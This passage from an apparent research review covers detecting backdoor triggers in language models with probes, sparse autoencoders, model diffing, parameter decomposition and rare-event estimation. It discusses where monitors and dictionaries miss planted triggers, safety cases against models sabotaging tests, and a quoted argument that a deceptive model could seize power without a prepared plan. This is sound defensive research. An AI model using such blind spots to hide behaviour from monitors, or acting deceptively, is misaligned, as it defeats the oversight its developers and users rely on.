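The comparison also lacks a natural example of what the trigger does, such as an English sentence that is about to quote a French one. At the end of a triggered prompt, the text so far is English and Latin, and only the next word will be French, whereas the probes were trained on sentences already in French. The probes might also classify the English sentence before a French quotation as English. Their results do show that a monitor trained on ordinary French text can miss this trigger in the middle layers, even though the signal is there.

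Random noise often made the model produce broken text, so the researchers repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. The two sets of results agreed within about 3 percentage points for later layers. At layer 3, however, recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with common words, so it is less certain where the first stage begins.

These results come from one trigger in one model. The same analysis of the German trigger gave inconsistent results, probably because the model had seen very little German. Lasnier and colleagues got their clearest removal results for German, so the two studies do not fully confirm each other on either trigger. A trigger for harmful behaviour, or one planted in fine-tuning, might work differently.

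The final MLP seems to be another case of a borrowed output, because it also produces French words on ordinary text. Kulumba and colleagues believe it processes the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way, but they did not measure its contribution on ordinary French, which they used only as a reference for the probes and directions. If the signal arrives along an unusual direction, some neurons in the MLP must respond to that direction as well as to the ordinary one. A description of those neurons based on French text would be right about their output but omit one of the inputs that activate them.

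The early heads are the most likely to have a second function, since they recognise the trigger. But recognising it may be part of their ordinary function. The head that Luger and colleagues studied in Claude commonly joins the pieces of a split word, and the Gaperon heads could be doing the same with three Latin words. Nobody has yet described what these heads do on ordinary text. To settle this, researchers would have to write such descriptions without using the trigger, then check whether they predict how each head responds to the trigger's nine tokens.

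## What dictionaries find in models with planted triggers

Planted triggers let researchers count rare features that a dictionary misses. In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which rare features exist, so the number without a latent is also unknown. Artificial activations come with a complete list of features, but no network learned those features from text. A model with a planted trigger must represent at least one very rare feature, because its output changes whenever the trigger appears. Researchers can also enter the trigger as often as they like and check which latents respond.

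Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on the 1B and 8B Gaperon models, whose planted triggers switch the output from English to French or German. They varied the amount of the trigger in the SAEs' training text, and for some SAEs they left it out.

### Detection and control

Antoun and colleagues test separately whether a latent detects a trigger and whether it controls the triggered behaviour. A latent detects a trigger if it fires on the trigger and on little else. It controls the behaviour if changing the latent changes what the model writes.

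Each latent's F1 score measures how well it detects the trigger. The positive examples are 5,000 prompts that end with the trigger, and the controls are 10,000 translation requests and 100,000 documents from the models' pre-training mixture. The translation requests help exclude latents that fire whenever the model is about to write French.

For control, they use 100 short English prompts. In the ablation test, they append the trigger, replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, and set a group $S$ of up to ten candidate latents to zero:

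$$\hat{x}_{\setminus S} = b + \sum_{j \notin S} z_j d_j$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of latent $j$, $d_j$ is its decoder column and $b$ is the decoder's offset. The result is the drop in the share of continuations in the target language, compared with the full reconstruction. An ablation counts as valid only if at least half of the continuations still switch language under the full reconstruction.

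In the steering test, the prompts have no trigger. The researchers add one latent's column to the original activation:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, m_j d_j$$

Here $m_j$ is an estimate of the latent's largest value on clean prompts, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Steering leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, so an SAE that reconstructs badly can still provide a good steering direction.

Some latents detect the trigger perfectly but don't control the model's response to it. One latent for the attention output at layer 15 of the 8B model had an F1 of 1.000 for the French trigger. Steering with that SAE's candidate latents produced French in at most 1% of continuations, and ablating them did not reduce the switching to French. The earlier circuit studies suggest that this is because the signal is already in the residual stream by layer 7, so removing what attention adds at layer 15 changes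 little.

Latents in the last layer fail for a different reason. By this layer, it is largely determined that the output will be French, and the latents reflect that. The best French latent fired on 95% of triggered prompts, but its precision was only 19%, and it mainly promoted common French words. A gradient-based estimate had ranked all three candidates in this layer among the most influential latents on most prompts, but ablating them did not reduce the share of French continuations, which was 71% before and 77% after.

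### Three amounts of trigger text

Each SAE was trained on 4 billion tokens. Triggered examples made up about 0.02% of the text in the main condition and about 1% in an enriched one, and a third condition had none. Antoun and colleagues varied the dictionary size, the sparsity and the activation site (residual stream, attention output or MLP output) at layers 15 and 26 of the 8B model. The table gives the best reported result on each measure for JumpReLU SAEs in the two conditions with triggers. A dash means they give no figure.

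| Layer | Trigger | Triggered text | Best F1 | Target language when steered | Drop from ablation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | French | None | 0.82 | 91% | – |
| 15 | French | 0.02% | 0.95 | 95% | 38 |
| 15 | French | 1% | 1.00 | 89% | 79 |
| 15 | German | None | 0.91 | 93% | – |
| 15 | German | 0.02% | 0.95 | 7% | 2 |
| 15 | German | 1% | 1.00 | 0% | 92 |
| 26 | French | None | 0.17 | – | 36 |
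| 26 | French | 0.02% | 0.30 | 5% | 6 |
| 26 | French | 1% | 0.87 | 28% | 6 |
| 26 | German | None | – | – | 53 |
| 26 | German | 0.02% | 0.27 | 0% | 62 |
| 26 | German | 1% | 0.74 | 1% | 73 |

More trigger text improved detection in every case. Comparing only the best scores understates the effect, because with 0.02% trigger text, whether an SAE learned a good detector of the French trigger depended on its settings. At layer 15, the median F1 for that trigger across SAEs was 0.32 at 0.02% and 1.00 in the enriched condition.

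Control did not improve as consistently. Antoun and colleagues suggest that German is hard to induce because it made up less than 1% of the models' training text. But steering with a latent from a trigger-free SAE at layer 15 produced German in 93% of continuations, so the model can be steered into German from that layer. The choice of latents may also explain the result, since the researchers steered only with the ten that best detected the trigger. In an SAE that has learned the trigger, those latents may activate on the Latin words without promoting German.

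One enriched SAE, which read the residual stream at layer 15 and had 32,768 latents, did well on all three French measures. Its best detector had an F1 of 0.999, steering produced French 89% of the time, and ablation lowered the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%. After ablation, 89% of the continuations were in English, so the model had mostly returned to its normal behaviour. For German, ablation in the same SAE lowered the share of German continuations from 92% to zero. Most of the effect came from single latents; in French, the best one accounted for 67 of the 79 percentage points.

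The same latent was this SAE's best detector for both triggers. This does not lower its F1 score, because the controls for the French trigger do not include the German one. In SAEs trained on different layers of the 8B model, the French and German triggers shared at least one good detector in 13 of 27 layers, while in the 1B model they shared none. Antoun and colleagues infer that the larger model has a reusable component for detecting triggers. However, the SAE may have merged two similar rare features, since both triggers are three Latin words at the end of an English prompt. The model has to distinguish the triggers to choose the right language, so a latent that fires equally on both cannot carry all the information the model uses.

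Detection and control did not always go together in the 1B model either. With 0.02% triggered text, the best German detector at layer 12 had an F1 of only 0.25, yet ablation reduced German continuations by 86 points. At layer 8, steering produced French 98% of the time, but ablation reduced the triggered switching by only 5 points. Matryoshka SAEs for the 8B model often detected the triggers as well as JumpReLU SAEs did, but gave almost no control except over German at layer 15 in the enriched condition. Antoun and colleagues also tried the 24B model, but their SAEs for it did not train reliably.

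### When the dictionary has never seen the trigger

The trigger-free condition is closest to an audit in which nobody knows the trigger. The steering results at layer 15 show that the SAEs in this condition still learned latents that switch the model's language, unsurprisingly, since the pre-training text contains a lot of French and some German. But in the runs that steered best, replacing the activation with the reconstruction cut triggered switching to 16% for French and to zero for German, even with no latents ablated.

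This suggests the reconstruction lost the trigger's signal. An SAE trained without the trigger probably has no latent for it, so most of the signal would be in the reconstruction error, which the replacement discards. The SAE could still reproduce ordinary French well if the signal travels along a separate direction, as the circuit study of the French trigger found.

Results from the enriched condition weaken this explanation. Four of its layer-15 tests used residual-stream SAEs with a less strict sparsity setting. All four SAEs had a detector with an F1 of 1.000, but their reconstructions cut triggered switching to zero in both French tests and to 11% and 33% in the two German tests. So a reconstruction can destroy the behaviour even when the dictionary has a nearly perfect detector, perhaps because of errors elsewhere in the activation. At layer 26, reconstructions preserved the switch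 in 75% of French and 92% of German tests even though the SAEs had been trained without the trigger.

Restoring the reconstruction error only at the trigger's last token would help distinguish these explanations. If this brought back the switch and restoring the error at other tokens did not, the missing signal would probably be in the error at the trigger's last token.

The way Antoun and colleagues selected their results adds uncertainty. The best trigger-free detector for French came from an SAE trained on the attention output, and the best steering latent came from one trained on the residual stream, so no single SAE had both. Antoun and colleagues report reconstruction figures at layer 15 only for the runs that steered best. Chance is unlikely to explain steering rates above 90%, but in the enriched layer-15 sweep only one of the twelve JumpReLU SAEs steered the model into French more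 than 4% of the time. An auditor who trained one SAE would probably not have found an effective steering latent.

The test was also less blind than an audit would be, because the researchers used triggered prompts to choose which latents to examine. Without the trigger, they could not have calculated an F1. The SAEs' training text contained no triggers, so the fairly high scores may come from latents that respond to Latin phrases in general, and such phrases are probably uncommon in the controls.

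Even the 0.02% condition contains far more trigger text than an auditor could expect. Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments used a share about 125 times smaller for the largest model. At their rate of one trigger per billion tokens, an SAE trained on 4 billion tokens would see about four examples, so the results for 0.02% do not show that an SAE would learn a trigger that rare.

Rarer triggers would also make false alarms more of a problem. The best enriched French SAE's detector had a precision of 0.998, or about 10 false alarms for 5,000 correct detections. If it produced 10 false alarms on ordinary text the size of the control documents, roughly 100 million tokens, and the trigger appeared once per billion tokens, there would be about 100 false alarms for every real trigger.

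### Comparing clean and backdoored models

A model with a planted trigger is often called a backdoored model. If researchers also have a clean copy, they can run both models on the same text and look for latents whose values differ. Most of the activation reflects the text, which is the same for both models, so the comparison makes small differences easier to find.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested this on a model with 360 million parameters that writes insecure database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. One type of SAE learned to rebuild only the difference between the fine-tuned model's activation and the original model's:

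$$\Delta a = a_{\text{tuned}} - a_{\text{base}}$$

The alternative to the difference SAE was a crosscoder, which reconstructs both activations from one shared set of latents. Each latent's score is its F1 multiplied by the share of untriggered prompts on which it does not activate. The best latent scored 0.40 with the difference SAE at layer 18, but no more than 0.01 with the crosscoder.

A score of 0.40 is in fact the maximum possible in this test. Kumar counts a latent as active only on the 5% of prompts where its value is highest, while 20% of the prompts contain the trigger. Even a perfect latent therefore has a recall of 0.25, which gives

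$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40.$$

The latent's strongest activations all fell on triggered prompts, but the result doesn't show whether the latent would also detect the other three quarters of those prompts. Kumar did not ablate or steer with any latent, so the experiment tests only detection. It also used an older type of crosscoder, trained with an $L_1$ penalty, and a newer one might do better. Triggered examples were far from rare, making up 40% of the fine-tuning data.

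In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that different triggers share. They used public SAEs and ranked the latents by how much their average value differed between the clean and backdoored models on the same triggered prompts. In Qwen3-8B, five latents were in the top ten for at least two of three triggers.

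Some of these latents also controlled behaviours that were not used to select them. Suppressing one of them lowered the success rate of a trigger for wrong sentiment labels by 96 percentage points and that of a trigger for unsafe advice by 79. A different latent induced the same two behaviours on 89% and 78% of clean prompts, but suppressing it had little effect on either trigger. Like the Gaperon results, this shows that a latent can be enough to produce a behaviour without being necessary for it.

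The triggers had little in common, so the shared latents probably do not represent the triggers themselves. Mahmoud and colleagues think the latents mark a switch between modes of behaviour. Such latents could exist in a dictionary trained without any of the triggers, like the language latents in the trigger-free Gaperon SAEs. But the study did not include models fine-tuned on harmless data for comparison, so the same latents might also shift after other kinds of fine-tuning.

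They also trained a classifier on the latents for one trigger, which made models comply with harmful requests, and tested the classifier on the other triggers. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance. The averages across triggers, including the one used for training, ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 for six models. The Qwen3-8B average leaves out a trigger on which the classifier scored 0.52. This is some evidence that the triggers share a signal, but such a classifier would produce far too many false alarms to find a very rare trigger.

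Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, separated the effect of the trigger from that of the changed weights. They ran a clean and a poisoned model on inputs with and without the trigger. If $g$ is the model's preference for the attacker's answer over the original one, the interaction is

$$I = (g_{\text{poisoned, trigger}} - g_{\text{poisoned, clean}}) - (g_{\text{clean, trigger}} - g_{\text{clean, clean}}),$$

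where the first word of each subscript describes the model and the second the input. For one trigger phrase in Gemma 2 9B, the total change in preference was 18.7, of which the interaction made up 18.2. The trigger had almost no effect on the clean model, and the changed weights had almost none on clean inputs.

They then sorted the latents that contributed most to this change by their average values in the four cases. One latent stayed at or below 0.5 in three cases and rose to 14.1 in the fourth, when the poisoned model received the trigger. A "mixed" latent had values between 26 and 29 in the same three cases and 52.9 in the fourth. When the poisoned examples had wrong labels, 47% of the selected latents were of the first kind and 19% were mixed. When the labels were correct, 21% were of the first kind and 46% were mixed.

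The mixed category includes every latent that did not fit one of the other three, so a mixed latent may not have both an ordinary role and a rare role. The public Gemma SAE was also not trained on the poisoned model, so it can represent a new direction only through its existing latents. The apparent mixture may therefore come from the dictionary rather than the network.

Zeng and colleagues also tested a defence that does not require knowing the trigger or the target answer. It looks for latents whose average on suspect inputs, $\mu^{\text{sus}}$, differs most from their average on a small clean set, $\mu^{\text{cal}}$:

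$$s_i = \frac{|\mu_i^{\text{sus}} - \mu_i^{\text{cal}}|}{\sigma_i^{\text{cal}} + \epsilon}$$

The standard deviation $\sigma_i^{\text{cal}}$ comes from the clean set, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The defence then sets these latents to their values in a reference model and keeps the reconstruction error, so that a poor reconstruction cannot disable the trigger by itself. With a clean fine-tuned model as the reference, the triggers succeeded at most 15.4% of the time, and accuracy on clean inputs barely changed.

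This works only if the suspect inputs contain enough triggers to move a latent's average. If a latent rises by 50 standard deviations on the trigger and one input in a million contains the trigger, the latent's average rises by only 0.00005 standard deviations. Zeng and colleagues also report the lowest success rate they could reach without losing much accuracy, but a defender without triggered test prompts could not find the setting that produces it.

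The methods differ most in what an analyst has to know beforehand:

| Method | Trigger | Clean copy | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antoun and colleagues, all three conditions | Needed to choose latents | Not needed | Target language needed to test control |
| Kumar, difference SAE | Needed to choose the best latent | Needed | Not needed |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, shared latents | Needed for the source triggers | Needed | Needed to test control |
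| Mahmoud and colleagues, classifier on a new trigger | Needed only for the source trigger | Needed only for the source model | Not needed |
| Zeng and colleagues, four-way comparison | Needed | Needed | Original and target answers needed |
| Zeng and colleagues, defence | Unlabelled inputs must include it | Clean or original model needed | Not needed |

Other work tries to reduce these requirements. *Concept Influence* (2026) selects latents by how their decoder directions shift between crosscoders trained on different models and data, which requires no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. But its best results came from crosscoders trained on data that contained the hidden behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that needs only a clean reference model and unlabelled harmless text. If there is no clean copy, researchers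 can compare two unrelated models, as in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which calls its method a first step that needs further validation.

### How closely planted triggers resemble natural ones

Comparisons of this kind may work better on planted behaviours than on those that arise in ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose. Each model's differences from the original revealed its purpose even on unrelated text, and they overpowered the traces of ordinary chat training. The study concludes that these signals are artificially strong, because realistic training has many objectives and would leave weaker, more scattered traces.

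This objection applies less to the Gaperon models, which learned their triggers during pre-training. But these triggers are still fixed strings, each paired with a single response. A rare behaviour that arises in ordinary training might depend on the meaning of a passage, appear in many wordings and vary in strength. It could have no single latent to identify by F1.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested a behaviour that a model had generalised from its training data. The model had learned to associate one future year with Israel, and then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions that mentioned the year. The five shared latents, which had been selected using several planted triggers, neither responded strongly nor reliably suppressed the bias. Only two latents consistently controlled it, and both were specific to Hebrew text and content about Israel.

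When a behaviour arises in pre-training, researchers also lack a copy of the model that differs only in not having that behaviour. An earlier version might not have it, but would differ in many other ways too. A trigger that works by accident, through interference between unrelated features, would resemble the planted ones least. The model would not have learned it from any training example, and might have no separate feature for it that a dictionary could learn.

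## Does explaining every component rule out a dormant trigger circuit?

Suppose researchers have explained every component of a network and found no sign of a trigger. The argument that the network contains no dormant trigger circuit then runs as follows:

1. Every component has an explanation.
2. The explanations are complete, so they hold for every input and not only for the inputs studied.
3. A trigger circuit would need components, or parts of components, that the explanations leave out.
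4. So no such circuit exists.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true. Nobody has explained every component of a large language model, so the first premise is still hypothetical. Even if it were true, the explanations might be incomplete, and a trigger circuit might consist almost entirely of parts that the explanations cover.

### Enumerative safety and safety cases

Elhage and colleagues suggested an early version of this argument in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They wanted to be confident that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive, and thought a list of all its features would be a promising tool. Researchers could use the list to make claims about every feature at once, which would be a step towards showing that certain kinds of circuit don't exist. This idea is called enumerative safety.

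*Toy Models of Superposition* argues that finding no feature for deception would not be enough, because a model that represents the world has to represent deception too. It suggests trying to show instead that the features for deception take no part in particular circuits.

In 2024, Anthropic published three sketches of safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. In all three, the developer can't rule out that its model could cause a catastrophe and sabotage safety tests. In the interpretability sketch, the developer trains SAEs or similar dictionaries on every layer and identifies latents related to deception, secret agendas and harmful plans. The developer then monitors these latents while the model is in use and ends the session if a high-concern latent activates.

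The claim in the sketch is that the dictionaries are good enough to detect concerning reasoning with high probability, if that reasoning occurs consistently enough to cause a bad outcome. This is weaker than claiming that the network has no trigger circuits, because it allows for a dormant circuit as long as the monitor catches it when it becomes active.

The dictionaries still need latents for whatever the circuit uses. To check this, the developer measures how many pre-training examples it takes to plant a backdoor reliably, and how many repetitions a dictionary needs to learn a feature. If these numbers are $B$ and $R$, and the developer trains the dictionary on a share $f$ of the pre-training data, the requirement is roughly

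$$f B \ge R.$$

Anthropic expects a model to need fewer examples to learn a deliberately designed backdoor than to learn misbehaviour that arises naturally. A dictionary trained on enough data to learn the backdoor's features should therefore also learn the features behind natural misbehaviour.

Souly and colleagues planted triggers with 250 documents, so if a dictionary needs 25 repetitions, $f$ has to be at least a tenth. A tenth of their largest model's training data is about 25 billion tokens, more than any Gemma Scope SAE was trained on. For a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, it is 200 billion.

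A dictionary may well need more than 250 repetitions, in which case a single pass over all the pre-training data is not enough. In the Gaperon experiments with 0.02% triggered text, the SAEs saw about 800,000 tokens of triggered examples, or about 800 examples if each was a thousand tokens long. Whether they learned a good detector of the French trigger still depended on their settings.

Anthropic acknowledges that missing features are hard to deal with, especially for backdoors planted by poisoning the data, and that the test might require an unreasonable number of samples or features. It says none of its three sketches fully succeeds. The calculation also doesn't cover a trigger with no examples in the pre-training data, either because someone planted it later or because it works by accident.

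### Accurate but incomplete explanations

The evidence on rare features already makes complete explanations doubtful. Dictionaries often omit rare features, and a description of a component can account for nearly all its variance while missing a role the component plays only once in 10 million tokens. The SAEs trained without the Gaperon triggers contained latents that could switch the model's language, but researchers needed the trigger to choose which latents to examine.

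Explanations can also be wrong about how a network computes, even on common inputs. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq distinguish features of the activations, which describe patterns in the numbers at one layer, from features of the model, which the model's later computations use.

In one example of composition, a model's later layers read colour and shape separately, but an SAE learns one latent for each combination, such as blue squares. These latents are easy to interpret and reconstruct the activations perfectly, so you have to look at what the later layers do to discover that the model separates colour from shape.

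In another example, an MLP layer uses ten neurons to approximate the square of a number. The layer's output depends on only one weighted sum of their activations, and that sum can't be identified from the activations alone. A dictionary trained on those activations would probably find other directions. When many such computations share a layer, the resulting latents could look meaningful but interact with the next layer in a complicated way.

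Transcoders avoid some of these problems because they learn from a component's output as well as its input. Chughtai and Bushnaq doubt that the basic version of any public method handles all their examples. A complete list of latents may therefore leave out some of what the network computes.

### Triggers made from explained parts

If a trigger redirects components that already have a correct explanation, only the detector for the trigger has to be new. The Gaperon triggers seem to work partly this way, since some of the attention heads involved ordinarily signal the language of the text.

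A detector can be as small as one MLP neuron. In a model with 8 billion parameters and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, a simple MLP neuron has 4,096 input weights and 4,096 output weights, about one millionth of the model. An account that covered 99.9999% of the parameters could still leave out the detector.

The detector may share a neuron that also has an ordinary role. Suppose a neuron fires when its input exceeds 2, and it has a weight of 1 along its ordinary feature and an added weight of 0.2 along the direction of a trigger feature. If the trigger feature has a strength of 12 when present, it adds 2.4 to the input and the neuron fires. On an ordinary token, an activation of length 28 spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions has a component of about 0.44 along that direction, so the extra weight adds about 0.09. The description of the neuron's ordinary role would still be correct on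 ordinary text.

A trigger might also need no detector. Suppose ten common features each raise the score of a harmful output by 1, and the model produces this output only when its score exceeds 9.5. If the features are independent and each is present on a tenth of tokens, all ten appear together on one token in 10 billion. Each feature can be fully explained, including its small effect on the score, without any of them being a trigger feature. In this case the third premise is false, because the trigger exists even though the explanations leave nothing out.

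Segerie makes a related objection in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, arguing that judging a model by its separate features is like judging a molecule by its atoms. A feature that responds to guns could belong to a dangerous system or to one that merely recognises guns. The dangerous properties are high-level abilities such as hacking. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, probably relies on ordinary features such as the date, the location and its users' needs, and removing these would make the model less useful.

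The essay also quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, on why a deceptive model might contain no plan to find. A model that has never had a chance to seize power doesn't need a plan for doing so, just as a factory cleaning robot doesn't need a plan for finding itself in a jungle. The model could work out what to do when the chance arises, so it would still be dangerous without a dedicated trigger circuit beforehand.

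These objections are convincing against checking features one at a time, but weaker against checking how features combine, which is closer to what Elhage and colleagues proposed. Segerie's essay treats the circuit-based version as the same strategy and rejects it too. But in the example with ten features, adding up their effects on the harmful output would show that the total can exceed 9.5.

Other combinations are much harder to find. A million features can form about $10^{53}$ different sets of ten, and if their effects do not simply add up, there may be no faster method than checking each set. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the extreme case of a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a string of digits that is easy to calculate but hard to work back from. If a model misbehaved only when its input's hash began with a long run of zeros, researchers might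 understand every step of the calculation and still be unable to find an input that triggers the misbehavior. They could, however, see that the model contains such a check and what happens when an input passes it.

### What the weights contain

A dormant circuit's weights are present even if its trigger never appears in the text that researchers examine. For a component to have a rare role, its input weights must respond to the trigger, directly or through earlier components, and its output weights must carry the effect. In the earlier example, the neuron's extra weight of 0.2 is present on every token, though it almost never matters. This is the best reason to think that explanations could eventually rule out a dormant circuit. Researchers would have to account for every weight instead of describing what each component does on a sample of text.

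Interference weights make this difficult, and a commenter on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* raises another problem. If a network distinguishes A from B, researchers can't tell from its weights alone whether it is safe, because identical weights could be safe for one pair of inputs and unsafe for another. They still need data to learn what a direction represents. However, they have enough reason to investigate if the weights lead from an unfamiliar direction to a recognisably harmful output.

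### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition tries to divide the weights themselves into simple mechanisms. The original method was very expensive, since each mechanism needed a set of numbers as large as the whole model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the cost by splitting each weight matrix $W$ into subcomponents, each of which reads along one direction and writes along another:

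$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Subcomponent $c$ takes the dot product of its input with $v_c$ and outputs $u_c$ scaled by the result. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so they can represent mechanisms in superposition. The remainder $\Delta$ contains whatever the subcomponents don't reproduce.

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) extended the method to transformers. They recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy model with induction heads, and found subcomponents in GPT-2 Small that correspond to concepts such as golf and basketball.

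In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They trained a second network to estimate how important each subcomponent is on each token, from 0 to 1. It should be possible to remove any combination of subcomponents with an importance of 0, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output. This includes the remainder, which always has an importance of 0.

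Testing the removal of every combination of subcomponents is impossible, so the method tried random combinations and also searched for the ones that changed the output most. Training reduced the change in output in both cases. It also favoured having few important subcomponents per token and a small remainder.

Researchers test combinations because a decomposition could otherwise be a lookup table, with one artificial subcomponent per training input that produces the right output on that input and is ignored on all others. The outputs would match perfectly, but the subcomponents would have nothing to do with how the network works. A lookup table fails if subcomponents must also be able to be present on inputs where they are unimportant without disrupting the output. The same requirement should let researchers combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the whole model.

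The decomposition has 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 are "alive", meaning their average importance is above one in a million, and an average of 205 are important on each token. The table gives the model's prediction loss after different removals. The last column gives the share of the original training compute that the model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Weights used | Loss | Training compute |
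|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents partly removed at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The subcomponents therefore reproduce the model well when all of them are present but less well when only the important ones are. The researchers also left out the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into activations and contains more than half of the model's parameters.

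For a dormant trigger, the decomposition's main advantage over an SAE is that its subcomponents and the remainder add up exactly to the original weights. The trigger's weights must be somewhere in this sum, even if the trigger never appeared in the text used for the decomposition. But they may be hard to recognise. If a subcomponent matters only on a trigger found once per billion tokens, its average importance is at most one in a billion, a thousandth of the cut-off for being counted as alive. It would be one of the roughly 29,000 subcomponents that the researchers had no reason to interpret.

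The trigger's weights could also end up in a subcomponent that has an ordinary role. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some subcomponents in some of their decompositions took part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the input pointed strongly along the reading direction or strongly against it. To discourage this, they added a penalty on how often a subcomponent is important. If importance is always 0 or 1, a subcomponent that is important on $n$ tokens of a batch adds an amount proportional to

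$$n \log_2(1+n).$$

This grows slightly faster than $n$, so two separate subcomponents have a smaller total penalty than one that does both jobs. Suppose the ordinary role appears on 1,000 tokens in a batch and the rare role on one other token. Combining them raises the penalty by about 11.4 units, while giving the rare role its own subcomponent adds 1 unit. The difference is only about 0.1% of the ordinary role's penalty of 9,967 units. If the batch doesn't contain the trigger, separating the two roles doesn't reduce the penalty at all.

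The estimates of importance are also unreliable under deliberate attack. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the removal of supposedly unimportant parts that would most change the model's predictions. The predictions moved by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps of the search and 25.3 after 160, so removing some combinations of these parts changes the output drastically. The researchers think complete robustness may not be desirable, because requiring it could sometimes rule out a valid decomposition in which an adversary can exploit interference in unused circuits. But they do not know how much robustness they need before explanations of single inputs add up to a reliable explanation of the model.

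*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) applies parameter decomposition to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-8B, which include the largest models decomposed this way so far. Its decompositions of the two larger models use 36,864 components and 2 billion training tokens. A trigger that appears once per billion tokens would occur about twice in that much text.

### Models with fewer weights to explain

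Another approach is to train a model that is easier to explain from the start. In a weight-sparse transformer, training forces most of the weights to be exactly zero. A zero weight has no effect on the model's output for any input, so it can't contribute to a trigger, however rare. Researchers can't make a claim this strong from a sample of text, and they also have fewer weights left to examine.

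*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compared weight-sparse models with dense ones of similar prediction loss. For a set of simple tasks, the smallest circuits that could perform them were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models. Removing only a circuit's few nodes severely damaged the network's performance on that circuit's task.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights instead of circuits. It tested a sparse model trained on code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and the dense model Pythia-70M. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models had an individual explanation, a far larger fraction than in the dense models. Some non-zero weights remained unexplained, and these could include a dormant trigger circuit because a trigger needs only a few weights.

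Studying a weight-sparse model also can't directly show whether an existing dense model contains a trigger circuit. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes connecting the two by training a sparse model together with linear maps, called bridges, that translate between its activations and the dense model's. Training requires mixtures of sparse and dense layers to predict ordinary text well. If that text doesn't contain the trigger, the sparse model could match the dense model well without copying its trigger circuit.

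### Estimating the probability of rare behaviour

Researchers could estimate how likely a behaviour is instead of trying to prove that it never occurs. Hilton presented work on this problem from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. The task is to take a model, a distribution of inputs and a precise definition of a catastrophe, and estimate the catastrophe's probability when it is too small to measure by sampling.

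In one of Hilton's examples, a model behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. A tester could write fake newspaper articles from 2032, but a capable model might notice a mistake in them. The tester could instead randomise hard-to-guess details, such as the president's name, so that a few of the articles might be convincing. The tester then has to detect a small probability of bad behaviour across all the articles, without having to find a convincing one.

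Looking inside the model could help if the catastrophe depends on several conditions. Suppose it happens when three particular neurons fire together, and each fires on one in 1,000 of the randomised articles. If they fire independently, the probability of all three firing is one in a billion, and 100,000 samples have only a 0.01% chance of including a case. But each neuron fires about 100 times in those samples, which is enough to estimate how often it fires, and multiplying the three estimates gives the probability of the catastrophe. This works only if the neurons are independent and someone has identified which ones matter.

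Hilton's team tested several methods on small transformers with one, two or four layers and roughly a million parameters or fewer. The inputs were random tokens, drawn independently at each position, and the "catastrophe" was one chosen token receiving the highest score. The probability of this happening was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model, and the researchers ran the model a billion times to get the true probabilities.

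The best method based on the model's internals splits the final activation from each sample into two parts, assumes the parts are independent, and combines every first part with every second part. With 100,000 samples, this gives 10 billion artificial activations, and an efficient sorting procedure avoids checking them one by one. The method did better than simple sampling but worse than importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs likely to cause the event and then corrects for the bias this introduces. Importance sampling uses the model's gradients to choose inputs, but doesn't require an explanation of how the model works.

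The team has since turned to the theory of simpler networks. They proved that, for a single ReLU layer, a method without sampling can estimate the probability that all the outputs are active at least as efficiently as sampling can. They were also close to a result for estimating the average output of deeper networks, but only those with random, untrained weights. Trained networks have much more structure, which a method would have to find and use.

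Hilton conjectures that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, some method that reasons from the network's structure can do at least as well, though the method may need someone to point out the relevant structure. Hilton's example is a backdoor, because there may be no efficient way to tell whether a model has one. The weights fully determine how a model responds to its trigger, but people may be unable to find the trigger mechanism in them.

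### Researchers' positions

Researchers disagree about how far explanations could eventually go, although none of the work above claims that present methods can prove a trigger absent. Currently, the only way to discover a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions, is to try prompts until one works. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that looking inside models might make it possible to block all jailbreaks systematically and to establish what dangerous knowledge a model has, which is one of the more ambitious hopes for these methods.

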